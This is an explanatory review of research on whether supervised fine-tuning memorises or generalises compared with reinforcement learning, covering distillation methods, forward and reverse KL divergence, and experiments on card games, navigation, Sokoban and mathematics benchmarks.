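# Does supervised fine-tuning memorise or generalise, and how far can distillation take a student model?

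## Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, distillation and the meanings of "memorise"

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are the two main ways to train a language model further after it has learned to predict ordinary text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training raises the probability that the model gives to example answers from another source. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The example answers in SFT often come from a stronger model, called the "teacher". This is known as distillation, and the model being trained is the "student". AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic noted in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

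Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, concluded that models trained with SFT tend to memorise their training data, while models trained with RL learn rules that carry over to new cases. If they are right, a distilled model should fail on cases that its teacher's examples don't cover. Whether they are right depends partly on what "memorise" means, and researchers use the word in at least four senses.

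### What the two methods optimise

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To produce an answer, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A complete answer drawn this way is called a rollout. A base model has been through only the first and largest stage of training, on a broad mass of text, and has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

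SFT starts from a fixed collection $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts $x$ and example answers $y$. The quantity that training reduces is the negative log-likelihood of the examples, which Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Big]$$

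Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ of the example, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability the model assigns. A token to which the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes the model hardest where the example departs from what the model would have written. The loss does not measure correctness, so it gives no reward for a valid solution by another route and treats a mistake in the example as a target like any other. During training the model also predicts each token from the example's preceding tokens, so it never practises continuing after its own mistakes.

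For reasoning tasks, each training example is a chain of thought followed by a final answer, and the loss covers both. Yu and colleagues claim that training on long reasoning in this way forces a model to learn how problems are actually solved. Their survey also lists severe overfitting and limited generalisation among the known weaknesses of standard SFT, so the claim is better read as one side of the dispute than as part of the definition of SFT.

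RL replaces the fixed examples with the model's own rollouts and maximises their expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

The reward $r$ is often 1 if an automatic check accepts the final answer and 0 if it does not. Chu and colleagues ran this check with a program called a verifier, which also returned a short text that the model could read before trying again. Any route to a correct answer earns the reward, however the model words it. But even a long rollout yields only one number, so the training procedure can't use the reward to locate the error in a wrong answer.

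A widely used RL algorithm for reasoning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, say eight, and the checker scores them. Each answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers those in the wrong ones. A cap on the size of each update, and usually a penalty for drifting from a reference model, keep the steps small. GRPO builds on an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Chu and colleagues used. PPO uses a second network, called a critic, to estimate how well the model is likely to do. The critic is typically as large as the model, according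 to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and GRPO does without it by using the group's average instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt, because an answer's advantage is calculated entirely by comparison with the rest of its group.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that in GRPO, when all of a group's answers are correct, or none are, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing beyond the drift penalty. A model therefore cannot learn through GRPO from a problem it never solves. Developers often begin with a round of SFT, known as a cold start, so that RL has some successes to reward.

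### Three kinds of distillation

Distillation now means training a weaker model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, traces the word to a narrower technique that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015. In that technique, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. In a later version, the teacher assesses text that the student wrote.

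Distillation on teacher text is SFT on answers the teacher wrote. Distillation on teacher probabilities gives the student more information at each position. If the teacher would continue a proof with "so" 60% of the time, "hence" 30% and "thus" 10%, a single written answer contains only one of those words, while the probabilities include all three and their weights. Sampled answers still give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, according to *On-Policy Distillation* by the AI company Thinking Machines, so with enough of them the student moves towards the same distribution as it would if trained on the probabilities.

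In on-policy distillation, the student generates a rollout and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the log-ratio is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training lowers the student's probability for that token. Thinking Machines illustrate this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the small student treated as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because it was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it.

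Scoring only the sampled token takes the least compute of the variants. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, describe it alongside two fuller ones, which compare teacher and student over the student's $k$ most probable tokens or over the whole vocabulary. Scoring only the sampled token can lower the probability of a bad token without identifying a good one. The student therefore gets little direct help in learning a continuation that the teacher favours but the student almost never produces, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*.

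| Method | Who writes the training text | Signal | What the developer needs from a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher text | Teacher | One target token per position | Written answers |
| Matching teacher probabilities | Teacher, or an existing dataset | Weights over many tokens per position | Its token probabilities |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Teacher's assessment of each token | Its probabilities for text it did not write |
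| RL with a checker | Student | One score per answer | Nothing |

Training is on-policy when the text comes from the model in its current state, and off-policy when it comes from anywhere else. Song and Zheng count even a student's own rollouts as off-policy if they come from an earlier stage of training. They also separate off-policy from *offline*, which means only that the collection of text is fixed in advance.

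The distinction matters because a model in use continues from its own output. If it makes an early mistake that its teacher would never make, it reaches a point that no training example covers, and the next mistake becomes more likely. Ross and colleagues bounded the resulting harm in 2011, in work on imitation learning that Song and Zheng summarise. If the learner has a small error rate ε on the expert's own path, the worst-case harm over T steps can grow in proportion to εT², so doubling the length of a task can quadruple it. Consulting the expert at the points the learner reaches improves the bound, provided that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes and the learner can absorb the correction. Experiments are needed to show how closely language models approach the worst case.

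### Why closed models mostly allow only text

The strongest models are available mainly through an API, an interface for sending text to a model on the company's servers and receiving text back. According to Interconnects, distillation in the technical sense is impossible through an API because it does not return the necessary information.

That is slightly too strong, though close to the truth for the newest models. OpenAI's API reference lists an option to return log-probabilities with the model's output. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported successfully requesting twenty alternatives per token from GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models states that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests to switch reasoning off, which appears to rule this out for those two models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI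 SDK compatibility*, the company's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for log-probabilities. Even an API that returned probabilities for the teacher's own output would not support on-policy distillation, which needs the teacher to score the student's words.

Even the text these models return is incomplete. According to OpenAI's guide, users can get a summary of the model's reasoning but not the raw tokens. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. An outsider who distils from one of these models therefore gets final answers and, at most, a paraphrase of the reasoning.

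A partial workaround is to have a closed model grade a student's answers in words, then turn the grades into rewards for RL. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used Claude models for this kind of grading. It said that campaigns by DeepSeek and two other companies had together generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called the campaigns a violation of its terms of service, and Interconnects notes that API providers have long prohibited distillation for competitive purposes.

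### The two directions of KL divergence

The methods above differ in how they penalise a student that cannot copy its teacher exactly. The standard measure of the mismatch is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same options,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes it. Forward KL puts the teacher's distribution first, so it weights each output by the teacher's probability for it, while reverse KL puts the student's first and weights by the student's probability.

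Take a teacher that solves a type of problem by method A 49% of the time, by method B 2% and by method C 49%. One student spreads itself evenly over the three methods. Another has all but committed itself to A. With natural logarithms, the divergences are:

| Student | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Committed | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

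Forward KL is lower for the spread student. The committed student rarely uses C, which the teacher uses about half the time, so C adds 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.02), or 1.57, to its forward KL, though A partly offsets this. Reverse KL is lower for the committed student, because the spread student uses B for a third of its answers and the teacher almost never uses it. B alone adds 0.94 to the spread student's reverse KL. Researchers call the forward direction mode-covering and the reverse direction mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the teacher's distribution.

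SFT on teacher samples minimises the forward KL. Its expected loss equals the teacher's entropy, a measure of how varied the teacher's choices are, plus the forward KL. Training the student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so only the KL term can fall. In the example, the entropy is 0.78, and the average loss is 1.10 for the spread student and 2.02 for the committed student. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse KL. However, *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) notes that recent methods also apply forward KL to text the student wrote, so the direction of the KL and the source of the text are separate choices.

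The contrast is easy to overstate. A student able to match the teacher exactly would score zero on both divergences, and reverse KL's preference for the committed student depends on how little probability the teacher gives to unlikely outputs. If the teacher's probability for B rises from 0.02 to 0.05, with the rest split evenly between A and C, reverse KL favours the spread student, which scores 0.40 against 0.59 for the committed one. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) derives more generally that reverse KL behaves increasingly like forward KL as the teacher's distribution flattens, although its experiments on large language models did not show the expected increase in average entropy. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) cautions that the distinction between covering and seeking does not fully explain the performance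 gap between the two objectives in language models, where vocabularies are huge and students are often much smaller than their teachers.

Forward KL can teach the student tokens it would hardly ever have produced, while reverse KL on the student's own text selects among things the student already does. The choice between them therefore affects how far a student can go, which is why Thinking Machines run SFT on teacher answers before on-policy distillation.

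The same trade-off affects how researchers measure success. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose that only method A solves half of a set of problems, only method C solves the other half, and neither student can tell which problems need which method. The committed student has a pass@1 of 49%, against 33% for the spread one. With ten attempts, the committed student solves 59% of the problems and the spread one solves 98%. A training method can thus raise pass@1 by concentrating the model on one approach while narrowing the range of problems it can solve, and a comparison that reports only single attempts would not show that narrowing.

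### Four things called memorising

The most literal meaning of "memorise" is to reproduce training text. Chu and colleagues use this meaning in a footnote, which defines memorisation as generating near-exact copies of training examples. The test is to give the model the opening of an example and measure how much of the rest it returns word for word. Ideally, the test also includes similar text the model never saw as a comparison, since some continuations are easy to guess.

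Their experiments instead measure whether a model sticks to its training rule after the rule changes. In their card game, GeneralPoints, the model must combine four cards to make 24. During training the jack, queen and king all count as 10. At test time the prompt changes their values to 11, 12 and 13. For a hand of king, queen, 2 and 2, the solution is 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 under the training rule and 13 + 12 − 2 ÷ 2 under the new one. A model that still gives the first solution is applying the old rule, even if it has never seen that hand and isn't copying an answer. Reading the wrong answers is essential, because a low score could also come from poor arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers.

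Researchers also speak of memorising when a model handles cases like its training examples but fails on harder ones that follow the same rule, such as problems with five cards instead of four or proofs three times as long. However, accuracy may also drop because longer answers leave more room for errors to build up, or because the model lacks the capacity to solve the harder cases. A useful control is to train a copy of the same model on the harder cases. If the copy also fails, the original's failure is only weak evidence of memorising.

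Finally, a model can lose older skills, which is often called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers test for this by scoring the model on tasks unrelated to the new training, before and after that training. A model can do well on every new case in its new domain and still fail this test. When Thinking Machines trained a model on internal company documents, they tracked both its recall of the documents and its score on IF-eval, a benchmark of instruction following. Methods other than SFT can also cause forgetting. Li and colleagues took a student that RL had improved and applied on-policy distillation, using the student's own pre-RL version as the teacher. The student's scores fell almost exactly to their pre-RL level.

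## The case that fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises

Much of the case rests on experiments in which researchers train one copy of a model further with SFT and another with RL, then test both on a task that differs from the training task in a known way. Chu and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model from Meta that accepts text and images.

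They began with SFT, which taught the model the answer format. They then started every run from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model), continuing with SFT in some runs and switching to RL in others. They compared the two methods at equal compute, and RL's total included both writing rollouts and learning from them.

### A card game and a walk through New York

In GeneralPoints, the model writes down each card's value before it gives its formula. For an ace, 3, king and 6, the formula 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1 gives the required 24 under the training rule, which counts the king as 10. Under the test rule the king counts as 13, so the same formula gives 33, and the model needs one such as 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3. Every test hand contains at least one face card, so the model must always use a card value above 10, which never appeared in training.

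Chu and colleagues show a model's attempt at this hand. The model followed the new rule by counting the king as 13, but it failed on the arithmetic. It wrote (1 + 6) × 3 + 13, which is 34.

The second task, V-IRL, is a navigation environment built from real maps and street views. The model follows instructions such as "turn right to face northwest", one action at a time. In training, the model could turn only to compass directions, so the correct action for this instruction was to turn northwest. In the test, it could turn only left, right, slightly left or slightly right, so the correct action was to turn right. The prompt listed the permitted turns, and the instruction contained both "northwest" and "right".

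Each task has a text version and an image version. In both, the model can try again after the verifier rejects an answer. It gets up to five attempts at each hand, and the hand counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

Chu and colleagues also kept the rules fixed and changed the images. They trained on black suits and tested on red ones, and they trained on New York routes and tested on 18 routes in nine cities around the world.

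| Task | What changed | Shared start (%) | After RL (%) | After more SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | Face-card values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| GeneralPoints, images | Face-card values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| V-IRL, text | Permitted turns | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| V-IRL, images | Permitted turns | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| GeneralPoints, images | Colour of the suits | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
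| V-IRL, images | City | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The GeneralPoints figures are shares of hands solved. The V-IRL figures for changed turns are shares of single steps that match an expert's route. This is a lenient measure, since neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes in the image version. The figures for new cities correspond to 3, 14 and 2 complete routes out of 18.

From a shared starting point, RL raised the score in all six tests and further SFT lowered it. The most striking SFT result was a drop from 80.8% to 1.3%. In a failure that Chu and colleagues print, an over-trained model had to turn right to face northwest. It could choose only among relative turns, but it still answered "northwest". The printed routes all open with a turn, and a second wrong attempt ends the route. A model that keeps using compass words would therefore seldom reach the forward steps, which are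 the same under both rules. That probably explains why the score fell almost to zero.

On the text version of the card game, the evidence that SFT does harm is stronger than the evidence that RL does good. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, reran the game with 234 test hands, a number that also fits Chu and colleagues' percentages. (OOD, or out-of-distribution, describes test cases that differ from the training cases in a stated way.) On 234 hands, RL's gain is eight hands, which chance could easily produce, while SFT's loss is 19 hands, which chance would rarely produce. The case for RL therefore depends more on the navigation and image results.

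In the image version of the card game, RL also made the model better at recognising the cards, while SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT fits the many reasoning tokens at the expense of the few that name the cards. But their reward included a penalty for misreading a card, so RL trained recognition directly. The SFT model also never learned the image version well, even under the rule it was trained on. Ten further SFT runs with other settings all stayed below about 30%, so SFT's poor transfer on this version may be due as much to weak learning as to memorising.

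### Retries, and the starting points from which RL fails

RL's gain under the new card values grew with the number of attempts the model had at each hand. At equal compute, RL raised the score by 0.48 percentage points with one attempt, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. RL may therefore have taught the model, in part, how to recover after a failure message.

SFT had less chance to teach this because its examples were single correct answers with no failed attempts. Chu and colleagues tested that explanation by training on examples whose prompts included earlier errors and the checker's messages, but the score under the new rule still fell. They concluded that the memorising comes from SFT itself rather than the data. One extra dataset for one card game is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially as every prompt still gave the face cards the same values, so nothing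 in training showed that the values could change.

Chu and colleagues themselves report two limits on RL. It failed in every run when they applied it to the original Llama model without SFT first. The model rambled, and in one example in the paper it began writing a Python program to search for the answer, so its output contained nothing the checker could reward. They add that this may depend on the model, since DeepSeek had success with RL alone on a different one. RL also failed to restore the score of an SFT checkpoint so over-trained that it got under 1% of steps right with the new turns.

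They therefore compare more SFT with a switch to RL after a moderate amount of SFT, not with RL alone.

### When the damage happens

In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) tracked performance on the same card game throughout training. Llama's accuracy under the new card values rose to 17.5% early in SFT, then fell to 9.0% by the end, while its accuracy under the training rule kept climbing. RL from that end point brought accuracy under the new values back to 15.4%, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B went from 19.7% to 17.1% and back to 19.7%, though that swing amounts to only six hands. Jin and colleagues concluded that RL mostly restores what SFT has damaged and adds little new.

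The fuller study with 234 hands, by the same lead author, started RL from many different SFT checkpoints. For Llama, RL helped only from a middle range of checkpoints, where the model already solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule. RL seldom beat the best early SFT checkpoint. In a series of runs with Qwen, RL from some late checkpoints lowered the score, in one case from 18% to 9%. Jin and colleagues found the same rise and fall outside the game. As Qwen2.5-7B was trained on worked reasoning, its average on six unrelated benchmarks fell from a peak of 55.3 to 51.1, and RL on mathematics problems then raised it to 54.6.

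They also propose an explanation for the failure in the card game. Once the model has learned the answer format, it starts to misread face cards under the new rule more often, giving them their old values, while its arithmetic keeps improving. Accuracy rises until these errors outweigh the gains in arithmetic, then falls. Poor arithmetic alone would not produce this pattern, which supports Chu and colleagues' reading of the low scores.

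These results weaken the claim that RL gives a model new general ability, at least in this game. Defenders of the original view can still reasonably reply that a developer can't identify the best checkpoint without knowing how the task will change. Training loss and accuracy under the training rule both keep improving after the early peak, so the developer can find it only by testing on the changed task.

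### Whether the models copied anything

Chu and colleagues' footnote uses "memorise" to mean near-exact copying, which none of these tests measures. The model that answered "northwest" had learned a procedure that works on any route, and it kept using that procedure when the instructions in the prompt did not allow it.

The card game gives a model more opportunity to copy solutions from training. Four cards have only 1,820 possible combinations of ranks, ignoring order, and Jin and colleagues trained Llama on about 100,000 examples. The model has probably seen most of these combinations, so some of its success under the training rule could come from remembered solutions. Testing it on combinations kept out of training would distinguish memory from calculation.

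*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) tested directly for copying. A model shown the first 50 tokens of a prompt from its RL training reproduced the next 50 for fewer than 0.5% of prompts, even after 70 passes through the data. The test used prompts because RL has no fixed answers to copy.

Such low rates may partly reflect how they were measured. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that models readily reproduce training data from RL as well as SFT, and estimated that approximate string matching would have missed at least nine-tenths of the extracted data. Chu and colleagues' evidence against prolonged SFT is strong only in showing that it ties models to the training rule.

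### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, made a similar comparison using training methods that developers use in practice. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter base model, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. The SFT copy was distilled from the larger Qwen3-32B by training on chains of thought that the larger model wrote. The researchers kept only the chains that ended in the correct answer, a procedure called rejection sampling. The RL copy received no worked solutions and trained with GRPO, using a reward that depended only on whether its final answers were correct.

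They then tested both copies on twelve benchmarks in three groups. One group covered mathematics, and another covered reasoning in science questions, programming, planning and medical exams. The remaining four benchmarks tested conversation about a passage, instruction following, common sense about time, and telling true statements from invented ones.

| Average score over four benchmarks | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
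|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The 51.0 is the mean of the four RL scores that Huan and colleagues list. Their own table prints 60.0, which doesn't match them.)

SFT on mathematics helped with other kinds of reasoning, though not all. It raised the planning score from 10.7 to 68.6, slightly above RL's 65.4, but programming fell from 29.7 to 21.9, while RL raised it to 40.6. The serious damage was on non-reasoning tasks. Instruction following dropped from 69.2 to 42.3 after SFT and was 70.0 after RL. A second SFT copy, trained on answers the teacher wrote with its thinking mode off, also got worse, with an average of 29.0. This is catastrophic forgetting, a different failure from the one in the card game.

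Some of the lost points may reflect badly formatted answers more than lost knowledge. On the benchmark of invented statements, the SFT copy scored 2.3, whereas guessing yes or no would score about 50. A score near zero suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected form. Users would still be worse off, but this problem is easier to fix than a loss of ability.

Huan and colleagues also checked publicly available models with an index that divides a model's relative gain outside mathematics by its relative gain in mathematics. All nine SFT models they list got worse at non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six RL models improved and the sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, got slightly worse. The comparison isn't decisive, because the two groups had different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models started from models already trained to follow instructions, while all six RL models started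 from base models, which had less of that skill to lose.

In a second, more informative matched pair, the gap persisted even though the training data covered many subjects besides mathematics. Both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and trained on General-Reasoner. On non-reasoning tasks, the SFT model got worse despite training on 232,000 examples, with an index of −57, while the RL model improved, with an index of +39.

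### How far each method moves the model

Huan and colleagues looked for a cause by measuring how far each method had shifted the model from its starting point. In one test, they had a trained model write an answer, then checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token. The average shift in rank was 0.98 for the RL model and 10.6 for the SFT model trained without the teacher's thinking. When asked for a resignation email, the RL model chose 14 tokens whose rank had changed, while the SFT model trained on the teacher's thinking chose 158, including many instances of "Wait" and "Hmm", which suit mathematical reasoning but add nothing to an email.

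KL divergence from the base model shows the same pattern. On the instruction-following benchmark it was 0.019 for RL and 0.283 for SFT without thinking. RL stayed close to the base model even though the researchers had switched off the usual penalty for drifting from it. They suspect it matters that RL trains on answers the model wrote itself. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was fifty times as high in their SFT runs as in their RL runs, and that could account for some of the drift.

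The amount of drift did not always match the amount of damage. Huan and colleagues also measured movement in the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. On non-reasoning tasks, the SFT model trained with thinking had moved only slightly further than the RL model (38.2 against 36.9), but its average score was less than half as high.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, repeated the comparison on two smaller Qwen models and examined the activations in finer detail. Their accuracy results mostly agree with the earlier ones. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of everyday common sense fell from 77.6 to 30.1 after SFT on mathematics, but only to 76.1 after RL. Using a tool that breaks the activations of several models into a shared set of features, they found that SFT quickly added many features that the base model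 lacked and discarded others, while RL mostly kept the existing ones.

They then picked out a few dozen features that were more active on questions that RL had taught the model to answer. Switching these off in the RL models lowered accuracy on those questions by 14 to 46 percentage points. Strengthening them in the base models raised it by 12 to 56 points, so Shi and colleagues concluded that the base models already had the knowledge. The selection of questions inflates both results, because the base models had got all of them wrong and the RL models had got them all right. Any disturbance that changed the answers would therefore tend to raise the base models' scores and lower the RL models' scores.

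RL does not always preserve a model's existing skills. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with 400 steps of RL and no prior SFT, its score fell from 74.5 to 6.5 on a safety benchmark and from 33.9 to 15.2 on graduate-level science questions.

### Evidence from other fields

The pattern also appears outside card games and mathematics. In robot control, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues reported success in about 75% of unfamiliar situations after RL and 55% after SFT. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reran that work and got a stronger SFT model by stopping its training early, but RL remained clearly ahead. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found RL consistently better than SFT for legal translation. It also lists similar results for document sorting, general translation and medical questions, and on the medical questions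 RL led by 8 points on unfamiliar data. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) studied tasks that combine familiar parts in new ways, and found that RL avoids copying the combinations that were frequent in training.

The gap appears in so many fields that it is unlikely to be specific to one game or model. But it may not be inherent to SFT, because these studies could share weaknesses in how they apply SFT. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) objects that Chu and colleagues trained without long chains of thought and that Huan and colleagues trained only briefly. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SFT generalises as well as RL when both have the same rollout budget.

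## The case that fine-tuning generalises under the right conditions

In Chu and colleagues' card game, GeneralPoints, every training prompt gave the face cards the same values, so a model could learn the game without reading those values from the prompt. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether this feature of the data, rather than SFT itself, caused the failure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on GeneralPoints and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid.

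The Sokoban examples were 3,981 positions on a 6×6 grid with one box. Each came with the correct next move ("up", "down", "left" or "right"), which a search program had found. For GeneralPoints, Lin and colleagues took 10,000 of Chu and colleagues' examples. Neither set contained a chain of thought.

The Sokoban puzzles used at test time were as hard as those in training, but the prompt renamed the moves. One version used 1 for up and 2 for down, another used letters, and a third used an arbitrary mix of symbols. In the card game, the prompt changed the value of the face cards from 10 to another number, such as 5.

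### A grader that keeps the old rule

Qwen solved 98% of Sokoban puzzles under the original instructions and Llama solved 92%, but neither solved any once the moves had new names. Accuracy under changed instructions typically rose briefly early in training and then fell to almost zero, much as Jin and colleagues had seen in the card game.

Lin and colleagues then built "fake environments". The prompt tells the model to answer with numbers, for instance, but the grading program still accepts only "up", "down", "left" and "right". A model that follows the prompt scores zero, while one that ignores the new instructions does as well as it did in training.

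Qwen scored 93% in the fake version of Sokoban and Llama scored 90%. In the card game, Llama solved no hands when face cards counted as 5, but it solved 68% when the instructions gave that value and the grader still used the old one. This was close to its 71% under the training rule. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they were applying the old rule.

Lin and colleagues agree with Chu and colleagues about what goes wrong, but explain it differently. SFT trains a model to predict the answer, and a sentence that is identical in every example can't help predict which answer comes next. The model therefore learns to rely on the parts of the prompt that vary, such as the grid or the cards, and to ignore the rest.

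Qwen's results in the card game don't fit this explanation. Qwen solved 61% of hands under the training rule and 23% when face cards counted as 5, but only 1% in the fake version. It was not applying the old value, so most of its errors must have had another cause.

### Varied prompts

If an unchanging prompt is the problem, varying the prompt should fix it. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues replaced the four move names with four random words and explained in the prompt which direction each word meant. In the card game, they gave the face cards several sets of values, such as 8 for all three, or 7, 8 and 9. The answers still contained no reasoning.

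The success rate with renamed moves rose from zero to between 84% and 92%, while the success rate on the original puzzles fell slightly. When face cards counted as 5, Qwen's score rose from 23% to 71% and Llama's from zero to 64%. Scores in the fake environments dropped to zero, as they should if the models had begun to follow the prompt.

*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) describes an earlier method, PAFT, that fine-tunes a model on many wordings of the prompt so that the model depends less on any one wording.

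Varied prompts helped little with the card values that Chu and colleagues used. When the jack, queen and king counted as 11, 12 and 13, varied prompts raised Qwen's score only from 6% to 7% and Llama's from zero to 6%. Lin and colleagues' conclusion that prompt diversity effectively resolves the failures Chu and colleagues reported is therefore too strong for these values. The models also had to do arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers, which they could not practise through varied prompts.

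### Worked reasoning and harder tasks

Including a chain of thought in the training examples helped with unfamiliar numbers. To produce these examples, Lin and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on each task with RL, sampled 16 answers from it for every prompt, and kept the correct ones for SFT. They also tested the models on harder tasks than any in training, including Sokoban with a 10×10 grid or two boxes, and card hands with five cards or numbers from 14 to 19.

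Each cell in the two tables below shows the percentage solved by Qwen, followed by the percentage solved by Llama. The figures for renamed moves are averages over the three sets of names.

| Sokoban | Original puzzles | Renamed moves | Larger grid | Two boxes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 64 / 53 | 35 / 30 | 19 / 8 |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 91 / 91 | 88 / 88 | 53 / 47 | 33 / 18 | 9 / 12 |
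| SFT, reasoning | 100 / 99 | 58 / 32 | 53 / 60 | 57 / 58 | 28 / 24 |
| SFT, reasoning, varied prompts | 100 / 99 | 98 / 96 | 74 / 67 | 58 / 58 | 40 / 30 |
| RL | 90 / 43 | 67 / 19 | 34 / 18 | 36 / 5 | 10 / 2 |

| GeneralPoints | Training values | Face cards all 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | Numbers 14–19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 61 / 71 | 23 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
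| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 78 / 82 | 71 / 64 | 7 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| SFT, reasoning | 95 / 96 | 90 / 91 | 86 / 86 | 80 / 80 | 26 / 18 |
| SFT, reasoning, varied prompts | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 | 84 / 82 | 29 / 23 |
| RL | 93 / 92 | 80 / 87 | 80 / 76 | 69 / 65 | 22 / 37 |

When tested on Chu and colleagues' card values, a model trained with SFT on reasoning solved 86% of hands, even though face cards had counted as 10 in every training prompt. This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that SFT ties a model to its training rule. In Sokoban, however, Qwen trained on reasoning with fixed prompts solved only 22% of puzzles with the arbitrary symbols. The models became reliable only when training combined reasoning with varied prompts.

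The comparison with RL is weaker than it looks in the tables. The original models earned almost no reward, so Lin and colleagues gave them ten steps of SFT on reasoning before starting RL. Even then, Llama reached only 43% on the Sokoban puzzles it trained on, and its low scores on harder ones are probably due more to a poor training run than to a limit of RL. Lin and colleagues also list prompt variation only among the SFT methods, so the fairest comparison is between RL and SFT on reasoning with fixed prompts. When the moves were renamed, Qwen kept 74% of its original success rate after RL and 58% after that form of SFT, while Llama kept 43% and 32%. In the card game, SFT kept slightly more than RL, except with Llama on five-card hands, where RL kept more.

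The best SFT examples also came from a model that had been trained with RL, so the results don't show that a developer could do without RL altogether. For each method, Lin and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average across the tests, which they could identify only by testing on the changed tasks. The study does show, on two games and two models, that SFT with the usual loss can produce a model that follows a changed rule.

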